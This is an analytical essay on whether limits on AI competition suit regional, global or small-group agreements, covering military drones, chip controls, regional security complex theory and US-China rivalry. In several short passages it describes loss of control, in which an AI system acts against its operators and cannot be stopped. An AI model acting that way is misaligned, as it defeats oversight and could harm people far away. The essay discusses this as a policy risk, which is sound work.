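# Regional versus global arrangements for controlling competition over advanced AI

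## What are states competing over, and who could agree to limit it?

States compete over artificial intelligence (AI) as a military tool and as a general source of wealth and power. Some governments have begun to discuss limits on that competition, but it remains unsettled whether the parties should be the states of one region, all states, or the few that lead the field. Few writers on AI have addressed this question directly. Much of the relevant reasoning comes from older studies of nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons, and some of it may not apply to AI.

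Which states need to join an agreement depends on the threat each one fears. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes the Russian Lancet drones used against Ukraine, which carry small Nvidia computers that recognise a target in the last phase of flight. These drones have a limited range, so the danger comes from one neighbour, and an agreement would be useless without that neighbour. It might ban weapons that choose their own targets or keep them back from the border. Officials in Washington worry instead that China will train a general-purpose AI system more capable than any American one. Such a system can run in a data centre thousands of kilometres away, so a border zone would not help. A limit would have to cover how the largest systems are trained and include some way of checking compliance on another continent. Neither a pact between Russia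 and its neighbours nor a US-Chinese deal on the largest models would address both threats.

### Three objects of competition

The first object of competition is military AI, which armed forces use for anything from intelligence analysis to weapons. Command systems that use AI and cheap drones that fly partly on their own are already changing the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East, according to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). AI also supports targeting. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to Kempkey and colleagues, who add that neither side had yet fielded fully autonomous swarms. Most drones in use are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The Pentagon plans to buy about 340,000 small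 drones for $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* (2026). That is under $3,000 each, a price many states can afford.

"Advanced AI", like "frontier AI", refers to the most capable general-purpose systems, which companies train with very large amounts of computing power and sell mostly for civilian work. Rivals fear what such a system might make possible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the main worries, which are that a far more capable AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence leak-proof, and so cancel out a nuclear deterrent. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) devised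 them, and that other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues answer that the fear, even if unjustified, could make states quicker to attack in a crisis. They do not think that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators in May 2026 that the US lead over China was six to twelve months (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, 2026).

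States also compete over the inputs to both: talent, electricity and above all compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. A government that controls an input can deny it to others. In October 2022 the United States restricted the export of high-end AI chips to China, including chips made abroad with American equipment. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, explain that this was possible because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through a few chokepoints, and American companies dominate one of them, the manufacturing equipment. Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, is another point of pressure, and a military crisis there was possible long before AI became a concern.

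Knowledge is much harder to keep from rivals. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how quickly it spreads through published papers, poached researchers and training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads can last for decades when they depend on factories and tacit skill, as with the machines that print the most advanced chips.

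The three objects overlap, but a limit on one would not necessarily limit the others. A cap on the huge clusters of chips that train leading models would not affect the small module in a Lancet. A ban on autonomous weapons would not slow the training of a general-purpose model, even though, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, such models have abilities that matter for security, such as helping with cyberattacks.

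### Is it an arms race?

Scholars mostly do not call this competition an arms race, at least for AI as a whole, though politicians and newspapers often do. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they tend to reject the label, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy rather than a specific weapon. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, made the same point when he told the New York Times that nobody talks about an electricity arms race, in a report that The Indian Express ran as *Mutually automated destruction* (2026). Arbel and Tokson also object to the word "race", because this competition has no finish line and a leader who speeds up tends to make the others speed up too.

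Many of the same scholars are readier to use the term "arms race" for military applications. Hatz notes agreement that a wider technology race could contain an arms race in military AI, and Eslami, Vieira and colleagues apply the term to AI in command systems and military doctrine in *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*. Competition over autonomous drones illustrates why. Chinese forces showed drones that can fly by themselves alongside fighter jets at a parade in September 2025. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind and pushed American companies to hurry. The following March, the defence company Anduril began making a similar aircraft in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

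Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, rejects the label even here. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more states of roughly comparable strength, each shaping its policy around the other, must raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race the increase exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably fit the description as a pair, but argues that the spending does not. He cites an estimate of $5 billion for American military AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In an interview written up by Rodriguez, he puts the share at roughly 1 per cent and speaks of an "adoption competition".

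The figures for 2026 weaken that argument but do not overturn it. The Pentagon asked Congress to raise the budget of a single office for autonomous systems from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, within a total request 42 per cent larger than the year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Growth of 42 per cent would easily pass Wallace's threshold. But as of October, Congress had not approved the special package that held most of the drone money, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026), and the bill described in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* (2026) offered $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. Little of the request is for AI itself. ExecutiveGov's breakdown of $53.6 billion for drones gives $4.5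 billion to "collaborative autonomy" and far more to buying drones, counter-drone defences and logistics. All of the drone money plus the $46 billion that the administration wanted for government AI infrastructure would still be about 7 per cent of the defence request. The test also requires both sides to surge, and these figures cover only the United States.

Some writers think the critics go too far. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see significant analogies between an arms race and a race to superintelligence, because a state that wants to preserve its relative power must keep pace in either. Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and colleagues (2025), in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, take a middle position in which motives of security, profit and status mix, and states rarely take their chances to cooperate. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), policymakers and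 industry leaders, especially in the United States, invoke the idea of an arms race to resist regulation at home and minimize international constraints.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which is more useful for deciding who needs to agree with whom. In Robert Jervis's classic 1978 definition, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. The others respond, and the first state may end up no better off, or worse. This can happen without a surge in spending. Scharre's main example is speed. If one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its rival has a reason to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Commanders on both sides could then end up with less control over the war than either wanted. His historical example is poison gas, which Germany pursued in the First World War partly out of fear of French work on it. Gas increased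 the suffering of both armies without giving either much advantage.

AI makes the dilemma harder to escape because outsiders cannot easily measure it. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments may look at the same systems and reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Arbel and Tokson argue that when a government announces a race, other countries see its investments as aggressive, which brings on the rivalry it claimed to be answering. Both problems can arise between neighbours with drones or between distant powers with data centres.

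### What an agreement could contain

Arms control means agreed limits on developing, holding or using a military capability, and the term usually also covers measures that only reduce the risk of war. The simplest form is a ban, such as the one on anti-personnel landmines. Numerical limits cap how many weapons states may keep, as New START did for American and Russian nuclear arms. Limits on use restrict what armies may do with a weapon they are allowed to keep. Non-proliferation agreements keep the underlying technology from spreading. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notifications, reduce misunderstanding without limiting capability. Lamberth and Scharre suggest one for AI, a code of conduct for uncrewed ships modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies.

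Past efforts to limit weapons suggest what is realistic for AI. Lamberth and Scharre find that total bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Maritime law once required submarines to surface, give warning and take a merchant crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but complying exposed its submarines even to lightly armed merchant ships. States also keep weapons that work, which is why chemical weapons have been easier to outlaw than nuclear ones. This history points to narrow limits on AI. A ban on all military AI would be like a nineteenth-century promise not to use industry in war, but states could conceivably forbid particular uses.

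Under any of these agreements, each party needs a way to verify that the others comply. Inspections involve a trade-off even for ordinary weapons, because what reassures a rival may also show it where to strike. Software adds another difficulty, because a state could pass an inspection and then install a different program. Lamberth and Scharre see four ways to respond. States could accept much more intrusive inspection, perhaps with continuous monitoring. They could limit physical features that anyone can observe, for instance by banning all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. They could regulate visible behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel. Or they could control the chips, which suits advanced AI best, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Running a finished model takes far fewer, so chip controls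 are much less effective once a model has leaked.

### Who could agree

Existing agreements illustrate the possible groupings. New START had two parties. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that restricts missile exports, is a small-group arrangement, in which membership depends on capability or interest rather than geography. It began in 1987 with seven industrial states that had missile technology and wanted to stop its spread. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco is regional and keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the Caribbean. The Chemical Weapons Convention is global, since any state may join and nearly all have. Small-group arrangements have also been proposed for AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control a poor fit for human-level AI and suggests an "AI cartel"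 instead.

A deal between the United States and China would be neither regional nor global in the ordinary sense, because the two countries are on opposite sides of the Pacific and the deal would bind no one else. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report an understanding of that sort from November 2026. States therefore have options besides regional and global agreements, and a state that finds one route blocked can try others.

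Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the Cold War that an agreement has a better chance when it needs fewer states, but that it must include more states the more widely a weapon spreads. Washington and Moscow could settle matters between themselves, or draft a treaty such as the one on outer space and let other countries follow. Only a few countries have the compute to train the leading AI models, so an agreement among them might cover most of that training. Military AI has already spread more widely. India, Israel and Iran are investing in it, and The Indian Express notes that countries from Turkey to Pakistan could follow.

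## Why do security fears cluster by region, and would fears about AI do so?

Most states worry more about their neighbours than about distant countries. Barry Buzan, a scholar of international relations at the London School of Economics, began to build regional security complex theory on that observation in 1983. He revised it over the next twenty years, chiefly with Ole Wæver of the University of Copenhagen. The theory helps identify which states' fears depend on one another, and therefore which states would have to take part in a settlement. Buzan and Wæver did not develop it with AI in mind, so applying it to AI stretches it.

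### How neighbours' fears interlock

In Buzan's early definition, a security complex is a group of states whose "primary security concerns link together sufficiently closely" that nobody can realistically consider one state's security apart from the others'. Stivachtis (2021), in *A Mediterranean Region?*, explains that such groups form because military and political threats are more potent at short range, so governments attend first to the states next door. Greece, for example, worries more about Turkey than about its other neighbours. If Greece buys aircraft to feel safer, Turkey has a reason to respond. This is the security dilemma again, and soon neither country's defence plans make sense without the other's. No world government exists to protect states from one another, so in principle every state faces this dilemma with every other, though geography makes it much sharper between some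 pairs than others.

Neighbours fear each other partly because they are within reach, but also because they have more to quarrel about. Balance-of-power theorists expect states to change friends and enemies as power shifts. Buzan thought these relationships, which he called patterns of amity and enmity, were much more durable because they grow out of border disputes, ideology and long memory. Amity ranges from real friendship to a mere expectation of protection, enmity consists of suspicion and fear, and a wide range of indifference lies between them. The difference between reach and motive matters for AI because software changes which countries a state can hurt far more than it changes the state's motives.

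Governments can belong to a security complex without knowing it. As Stivachtis notes, they usually see the threats others pose to them much more clearly than the threats they pose to others, so few of them see the whole pattern.

### What securitisation added

The early version treated threats more or less as facts that an outside observer could infer from how states behaved. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, instead described security as a type of politics. Their central idea was securitisation, the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. As Acharya (2007) summarises it in *The Emerging Regional Architecture of World Politics*, somebody, usually a political leader, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something with a right to survive, such as a state, a nation or the world's rainforests. Desecuritisation moves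 the issue from emergency mode back into ordinary politics.

The definition changed to match, and it now describes the members of a complex as "units" whose efforts to securitise or desecuritise issues depend so much on one another that nobody can reasonably analyse or resolve their security problems separately. The word "units" allows for actors other than states. The word "resolve" adds a practical test that the early definition lacked, which is whether the members could settle the problem among themselves. Buzan and Wæver then applied the theory to every region of the world in *Regions and Powers* (2003).

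*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) describes how American officials have presented Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Whether that works depends on the audience, and European companies that have had good experiences with Chinese technology may not accept it. An analyst using Buzan's early version of the theory would have asked whether the hardware was dangerous. Since 1998, the analyst also has to ask whether Europeans come to treat it as dangerous, because if they don't, the fear stays confined to Washington.

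### Boundaries, powers and relationships

A security complex ends where states become indifferent to each other's security. Israel and Syria have an intense security relationship and clearly belong to the same complex, while the weak link between Israel and Pakistan suggests a boundary somewhere between them. Some states, which the theory calls insulators, sit between two complexes and have security concerns in both. Turkey is the usual example.

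The boundaries between regional security complexes can be difficult to draw, and the same difficulty arises with AI. In the Mediterranean, for example, Buzan puts the northern shore in a European complex and the southern and eastern shores in a Middle Eastern one. Stivachtis argues for a single Mediterranean complex, partly because energy and migration tie the shores together. Both groupings are defensible, and the choice between them depends largely on which threat one has in mind.

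Complexes also differ in how many major powers they contain. Acharya counts eleven complexes in the 2003 scheme. Seven are "standard" complexes, such as South Asia and the Middle East, which have no power of global rank, so local powers determine the balance of power. North America, the former Soviet area and the Europe of the European Union (EU) are "centred" on one great power or a strong common institution. East Asia is the only complex with more than one great power.

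Relationships among a region's states matter as much as their strength. In a conflict formation, states fear war and expect violence. In a security regime, they still fear war but follow agreed rules that limit conflict. In a security community, they no longer prepare to fight each other. Buzan's first version of the theory covered only areas of intense rivalry, such as India and Pakistan. The later version also includes groups of states that cooperate closely, because their security is just as connected.

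A large change in power, friendships or membership alters the security complex itself. This part of the theory isn't specific to AI, but it is easy to apply. Military AI would change the complex from within if it gave one member a decisive lead over its neighbours. It might also draw in previously indifferent states if it gave members weapons with a much longer reach.

### Outside powers and linked regions

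Outside powers sell arms, sign alliances and open bases in most regions, which the theory calls penetration. This usually feeds a local rivalry without replacing it. In the Middle East, for example, the superpowers supported local enmities but had not created them, and Israel and Syria remained enemies after the Soviet Union collapsed. E-International Relations' *The Origins of Regionalism in the EU and ASEAN* describes a more drastic kind of involvement, overlay, in which global powers move directly into a region and subordinate its security relations to their own. Overlay normally involves stationing large forces in the region. The European complex disappeared under overlay during the Cold War, when American and Soviet armies faced each other across the continent.

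AI creates a form of dependence that fits neither term well. A country may run its government on rented foreign data centres, or guide its drones with foreign chips, without hosting any foreign soldiers. The supplier could still influence how that country fights. Penetration is the closer match, but someone looking only for the theory's usual evidence of it, such as bases and alliances, would miss much of the supplier's influence.

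The regional pattern largely does not apply to superpowers. Stivachtis notes that states come into closest contact with their neighbours unless the means of transport and communication are very unevenly distributed. A superpower is an exception because its worldwide bases, large navy and long-range missiles let it threaten or protect countries almost anywhere, and its main rival may be on another continent. In 2003 Buzan and Wæver recognised one superpower, the United States, followed by four great powers: China, Japan, Russia and the EU. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect American fears about Chinese AI, or Chinese fears about American AI, to stop at a regional boundary.

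Scholars disagree about whether a major power can belong to a region other than its own. Paul, in *International Relations Theory and Regional Transformation*, counts major powers that are heavily involved in a region as part of its system, so the United States might belong to the East Asian complex. Buzan and Wæver object to this kind of definition and hold that a region must be a geographical cluster much smaller than the whole system. In their chapter on levels of analysis, they criticise the political scientists David Lake and Patrick Morgan for defining regions in ways that blur the regional and the global. The definition determines whether an American-Chinese agreement about drones near Taiwan would be a regional agreement or a bargain between a local power and an outsider.

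Asia poses a further problem because its security complexes have become connected. *Regions and Powers* lists China and Japan as great powers there, and India as the leading candidate to become one. China, India and Pakistan all had nuclear weapons, and North Korea possibly did. In *The South Asian security complex in a decentring world order*, Buzan (2011) concluded that the South Asian and East Asian complexes had not merged, but that China's rise was linking them in a wider "supercomplex". A year later, he judged that this supercomplex had taken shape. His evidence included overlapping membership of Asian organisations, the emergence of counterweights to China, particularly India, and American involvement in both regions. In a supercomplex, a limit that would otherwise suit two neighbours may be unacceptable to one of them because of a neighbouring third country.

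### Do AI threats weaken with distance?

This argument rests on Buzan and Wæver's premise that most kinds of threat reach a near neighbour more easily than a distant country. They hold that centuries of faster transport and communication have not changed this, but they asked whether international terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had undermined the premise. AI is a harder test because some of its dangers consist entirely of software.

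Fears about small AI-equipped drones such as the Lancet would cluster by region, because AI does not extend the drones' range. This argument is slightly weaker for rich countries, which can bring short-range drones close to a distant enemy by ship or aircraft, but most states cannot do that at any significant scale.

A cyberattack is about as easy to launch against a distant country as against a neighbor. Cyber conflict may still be regional, because governments tend to attack the countries they quarrel with, and many of these are nearby. Vetrescu (2024) uses the theory in this way to study cyber operations between the states of one region, past incidents there, and the influence of the EU and the United States. This approach makes sense if old hostilities carry over into cyber conflict. However, the theory needs evidence that attacks within regions outnumber attacks between them, which a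 qualitative study of a single region cannot provide.

Copied models fit the premise even less well. Once somebody steals or publishes the files of a trained model, a group on another continent can obtain them as quickly as a neighbour can, and can use them if it has the chips to run them. Ideas also cross borders, as DeepSeek showed by quickly matching OpenAI's reasoning method. Neighbours might still fear each other's use of a copied model more than its use by a distant group, but they could not remove the danger by agreeing among themselves, because other copies would remain elsewhere.

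Loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, is even further from what Buzan had in mind. It requires no enemy, since a friendly country could cause the accident, and an alliance with that country would offer no protection. Stivachtis does suggest that threats may spill out of a state unintentionally, as when economic failure on the southern shore of the Mediterranean sends migrants north. But migrants have to travel, so the nearest countries feel the effects most. An AI system with internet access could do damage far away before it did any nearby.

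In the preface to *Regions and Powers*, Buzan and Wæver explain that they developed their theory for military and political threats, where distance clearly matters. When they extended the idea of security to the economy, the environment and identity, they began to doubt whether those fears would form regions at all, or whether each sector would produce the same regions. Stivachtis points out that economic ties depend much less on proximity. This applies to compute, because a country's supply of advanced chips may depend on factories in Taiwan and decisions in Washington, wherever its enemies are.

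Under the theory, an analyst can handle this by drawing a separate map for each sector or one map that combines states, companies and other actors across sectors. Stivachtis prefers the combined map because effects spill over from one sector to another. For AI, separate maps are the better starting point, since an agreement on border drones would need different parties from one on the largest models. But separate maps can hide connections that matter in negotiations. For example, a government may refuse to give up drones if it cannot buy advanced chips.

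Digital threats may also become local in a less direct way. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, treat cyber security as a sector of its own, where what needs protecting includes networks and individual users. They argue that these become politically important through their connection to the state, the nation, the economy and the like. If the same is true of AI, a government will care about a leaked model mostly because somebody could use it to attack the army or the power grid, and may then think first of its traditional enemy. Fears about AI would then cluster by region even though the danger has no geographical limit.

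Max's argument, by contrast, implies that fear of another country's AI need not fade with distance and could even harden, though he does not discuss regions. He draws on a theory from social psychology that people picture remote things abstractly and familiar things concretely. Officials who rarely deal with a rival tend to rely on a simplified, ideological image of it. Neither Max nor Hansen and Nissenbaum measured how fears about AI are distributed, so answering the question requires looking at particular countries.

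Buzan and Wæver later added a concept for fears that are larger than any region. They had argued that most securitisation takes place between states and similar groups, because such groups can easily present each other as threats, whereas a speaker who warns of a danger to all humanity struggles to find an audience. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), they revisit this argument and concede that more securitisation happens above the level of these groups than they had allowed. They call it macrosecuritisation. A warning that AI could escape everyone's control is an example, and could in principle unite rivals. But a leader will probably find it easier to persuade voters that a rival's AI threatens them than that AI as such threatens everybody.

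### What critics dispute

Acharya's main criticism is that the theory is still about power and gives ideas only a minor role. He argues that norms play no part in it and regional institutions play little. Buzan and Wæver thought a region would very rarely go from fear of war to a security community, which makes it hard to explain what happened in western Europe and, to a lesser extent, in Southeast Asia and southern South America. Their answer to the charge of crude realism is that security complexes depend on patterns of friendship and hostility, and therefore on how governments interpret each other, so they do not simply mirror the distribution of power. This is fair, but it does not explain how rules or institutions change those interpretations, which anyone who wants to limit AI needs to know.

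Acharya also thinks the theory gives too much credit to the strong. He argues that regions are shaped more from within than from outside. The United States sponsored an alliance, the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, and local governments created the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as an alternative. The United States also initially opposed the ASEAN Regional Forum, a later body for security talks. On this account, weak states can shape the rules of their region even when great powers would prefer something else. Acharya cites comparative research finding that institutions founded by powerful states were not necessarily better at limiting violence than those founded by small ones.

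Following Lake and Morgan, Acharya distinguishes a security complex, in which states' fears are linked, from an order, which is how the states manage those fears. In his comparison, South America and Southeast Asia are both standard complexes, yet South America has become a security community and Southeast Asia only a security regime. The theory can help identify who needs to take part in negotiations over AI, but its most important limit for AI policy is that it cannot predict whether they will agree or whether an agreement would last.

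Other objections concern what the theory leaves out. Marton, in *Rethinking Empirical Analysis in Security Studies*, criticises the 2003 version for concentrating on states and military affairs, and for its treatment of space. The focus on states is a serious weakness when companies train the leading AI models. The broader wording of 1998 partly answers this, since a "unit" can be a firm, but the theory still explains little about what happens when a firm in one region supplies both sides of a conflict in another. Acharya adds that Buzan and Wæver pay too little attention to how regions learn from each other, though they do discuss material links. For example, an army in one region can copy drone tactics from a war in another without any quarrel with the countries fighting it.

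The theory is also hard to refute. Besides the main types, it allows for subcomplexes inside larger ones, "precomplexes" that have not yet formed and "protocomplexes" that have only partly formed, so almost any pattern of fear will fit some category. Buzan and Wæver say they were applying a set of concepts to history, not testing a single causal relationship. They also suggest that theirs may be the only real theory of regional security, since the alternatives are mostly typologies and checklists. Even if they are right, the lack of alternatives would justify using the theory but would not show that it is true. Researchers can learn about AI from it only if they decide beforehand what evidence would count against a regional pattern.

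### Three indicators for a real case

The theory's definitions suggest three indicators, although its authors never set them out as a test for AI.

One test of whether fears about AI cluster by region is whether governments name their neighbours as the source of those fears. This test follows from securitisation, and the evidence would be in military doctrine, budget requests and speeches. A general ambition to lead the world in AI does not count, nor does naming only the United States or China, unless the country named is a neighbour. Official statements can mislead, because a minister may exaggerate a threat to obtain money or keep quiet about a neighbour with whom relations are delicate.

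It also matters whether one state's AI programme or doctrine follows a neighbour's, because behaviour is a useful check on words. If a country forms a drone unit soon after its neighbour does, stations it on their shared border and trains it against the neighbour's equipment, their fears are probably linked. Timing alone is weak evidence, because both countries may be copying a third or reacting to the war in Ukraine. Rivals also respond to each other across oceans, as the Pentagon did when it hurried its drone programme after the Chinese parade of 2025. The pattern is regional only if neighbours respond more to each other than to distant leaders in AI.

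The remaining indicator, taken from the word "resolve" in the later definition, is whether the states of the region could settle the problem without outsiders. One test is to imagine that all of them had signed an agreement and kept to it, and then ask how much danger would be left. Most of it would remain if copied models could still reach them from elsewhere, or if one member were arming against a power outside the region. Nearly every region has some outsiders present, so a region should fail this test only if an outsider could wreck the agreement by refusing to cooperate.

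The indicators may conflict. For example, two neighbours may name each other as threats and match each other's advances in drones, while the chips and software in those drones come from companies on other continents. Their fear is regional, but a pact between them might not hold unless the suppliers' governments backed it.

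## Is the rivalry between the United States and China regional or global?

The rivalry is partly regional and partly global, and the two parts concern different kinds of AI. The United States and China could fight a war over Taiwan, and China's neighbours have to plan for one in which both sides use military AI. Each country's fear that the other will build the most capable general-purpose system is much less tied to the western Pacific. Most writers on the subject treat the rivalry as a contest between two countries and say little about the states around them, so there is less evidence for the regional part.

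### Taiwan and the western Pacific

Taiwan and its chip factories give the rivalry a regional focus. China claims the island, and the United States arms it. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. They mention this only briefly and don't estimate how much the risk would grow. Their claim is plausible, because AI makes the factories more valuable to two countries that might fight over the island anyway. But a war could destroy the factories, which gives both governments a reason for caution.

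Johnson shows in *The US, Indo-Pacific, AI and Emerging Security Technologies* that American and Chinese military planners had each other in mind well before today's AI models appeared. In 2016 the American defence secretary, Ashton Carter, called Russia and China the "most stressing competitors" of the United States, when Washington was worried about flashpoints including the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. The following year President Xi Jinping called for faster "intelligentization" of the Chinese armed forces to prepare for war against an opponent of similar strength, meaning the United States.

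These statements only partly satisfy the first indicator of a regional pattern, which is that governments name their neighbours as the source of their fears. The likely battlefield is near China, but China's planners name the United States, which is across the ocean, as the enemy.

Johnson also asks whether AI will leave the Indo-Pacific with two dominant powers or several. He expects commercial AI to spread, which would give smaller but technically advanced countries such as South Korea, Singapore and Australia more influence over time. Military AI is harder to copy because it takes specialised hardware, complex algorithms and the skill to use them in the field. He thinks this could concentrate leadership in the United States and China, and to a lesser extent Russia, in the near term.

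Johnson's evidence ends around 2020, and later figures on compute fit the forecast of two dominant powers better than that of several. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 machines and reports that about 75 per cent of their combined performance is in the United States, 15 per cent in China and about 10 per cent elsewhere. However, compute is an imperfect guide to military strength.

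### How China's neighbours have responded

The region's clearest example of military AI aimed at a neighbour is directed at North Korea rather than China. Johnson describes the SGR-A1, a partly autonomous weapon that South Korea developed to guard the demilitarised zone. The hostility between the two Koreas began long before the competition over AI, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not end it.

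Johnson predicts that China's neighbours, and American allies in particular, will have to pick a side. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reports behaviour that doesn't fit this prediction well. Japan and South Korea, both American allies, seem reluctant to fully support American export controls against Chinese companies. The South Korean president's chief AI adviser wants the country to have its own "sovereign AI", from chips to language models, and promotes the idea to countries in the Middle East and Southeast Asia that are wary of depending on either power. Some South Korean companies object that a national language model would divert money from practical applications and favour the biggest technology firms, one of which used to employ the adviser.

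These are mostly choices about trade and industry, and a government might behave differently in a war. South Korea can sell chips to both sides in peacetime, but it could not easily stay neutral if American forces on its territory joined a battle over Taiwan. Johnson includes Japan and Australia among the countries the rivalry will affect, but gives no example of either building military AI in response to China. We therefore can't tell from his chapter whether neighbours' AI programmes follow one another, which is the second indicator.

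Southeast Asian governments have tried even harder to avoid choosing. He and Heeks cite a 2024 study by the political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik of how these governments decided whether to let the Chinese company Huawei supply their 5G mobile networks. Kuik found that they hedged to different degrees, depending on how local elites weighed economic gains against security risks. Governments face a similar choice when they buy AI systems and data centres. ASEAN promised to cooperate on AI in separate 2024 statements with China and the United States. Khan (2026), in *Will AI tear down the wall or build another?*, writes from Malaysia that most of the world now has to ask whose technology will shape its economic sovereignty.

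Countries that hedge between the United States and China can still be drawn into the rivalry. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot was accused that year of training its models partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Whether or not they are true, they show how a Southeast Asian country can become part of the dispute just by hosting a data centre. This is a form of penetration, but it does little to create a regional cluster of fear, because Thailand's neighbours have no particular reason to feel threatened by it.

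### Why distance matters less for advanced AI

AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Johnson calls its victory China's "Sputnik moment" and says it spurred the national AI plan of 2017, which set the goal of leading the world by 2030. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to those of the United States, although DeepMind is a private company and AlphaGo was not a weapon. One country's AI programme therefore responded to another's, as the second indicator requires, but the two countries are on opposite sides of the Pacific.

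American fears likewise do not depend on distance, and they extend to whose equipment other countries use. Johnson describes a fear that China's "Digital Silk Road", the technology branch of its overseas investment programme, could let Beijing monitor the communications of every participating country.

Both governments look for partners far from East Asia. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), an American framework of early 2025, since abandoned, aimed to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China had enough chips to offer an alternative. It required foreign cloud companies that wanted easier access to American chips to submit plans for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that large American chip sales to China would help it build competing data centres around the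 world. These efforts resemble the Cold War search for allies, except that the governments now offer chips and cloud contracts.

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence, only one of which is clearly connected to the region. The most obvious danger is defeat, since at most one country can win and it might not be the United States. If the winner gained a decisive advantage, being far away would not protect anyone.

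The second danger Rendall and colleagues describe is war. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and weaker nuclear states might be tempted to hand launch decisions to machines. A country that was falling behind might also be tempted to attack before its rival pulled too far ahead. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed country would be extraordinarily dangerous. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a visible "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would make such a gamble more likely. A war might begin near Taiwan or with an attack on a data centre on another continent.

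The remaining danger is that people lose control of AI. Safe systems take longer to build than unsafe ones, so a race would leave less time and money for safety research. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. This danger could come from almost anywhere. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at human-level AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects probably never had enough compute to matter. Still, a US-Chinese agreement would offer less protection as better methods let others do more with less hardware.

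### How large is the compute gap?

The American lead in compute is very large and can be seen by comparing single data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at 81,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit that expresses the capacity of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Horinger has grown quickly, from 19,000 in June 2025, but Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

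These estimates are indirect. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers measured cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power the site could use, and inferred the number of chips partly from Huawei's sales. They checked the power figure against the site's electrical substation and backup generators. Because the larger site has fourteen times the capacity, an error of 20 or 30 per cent would hardly affect the comparison.

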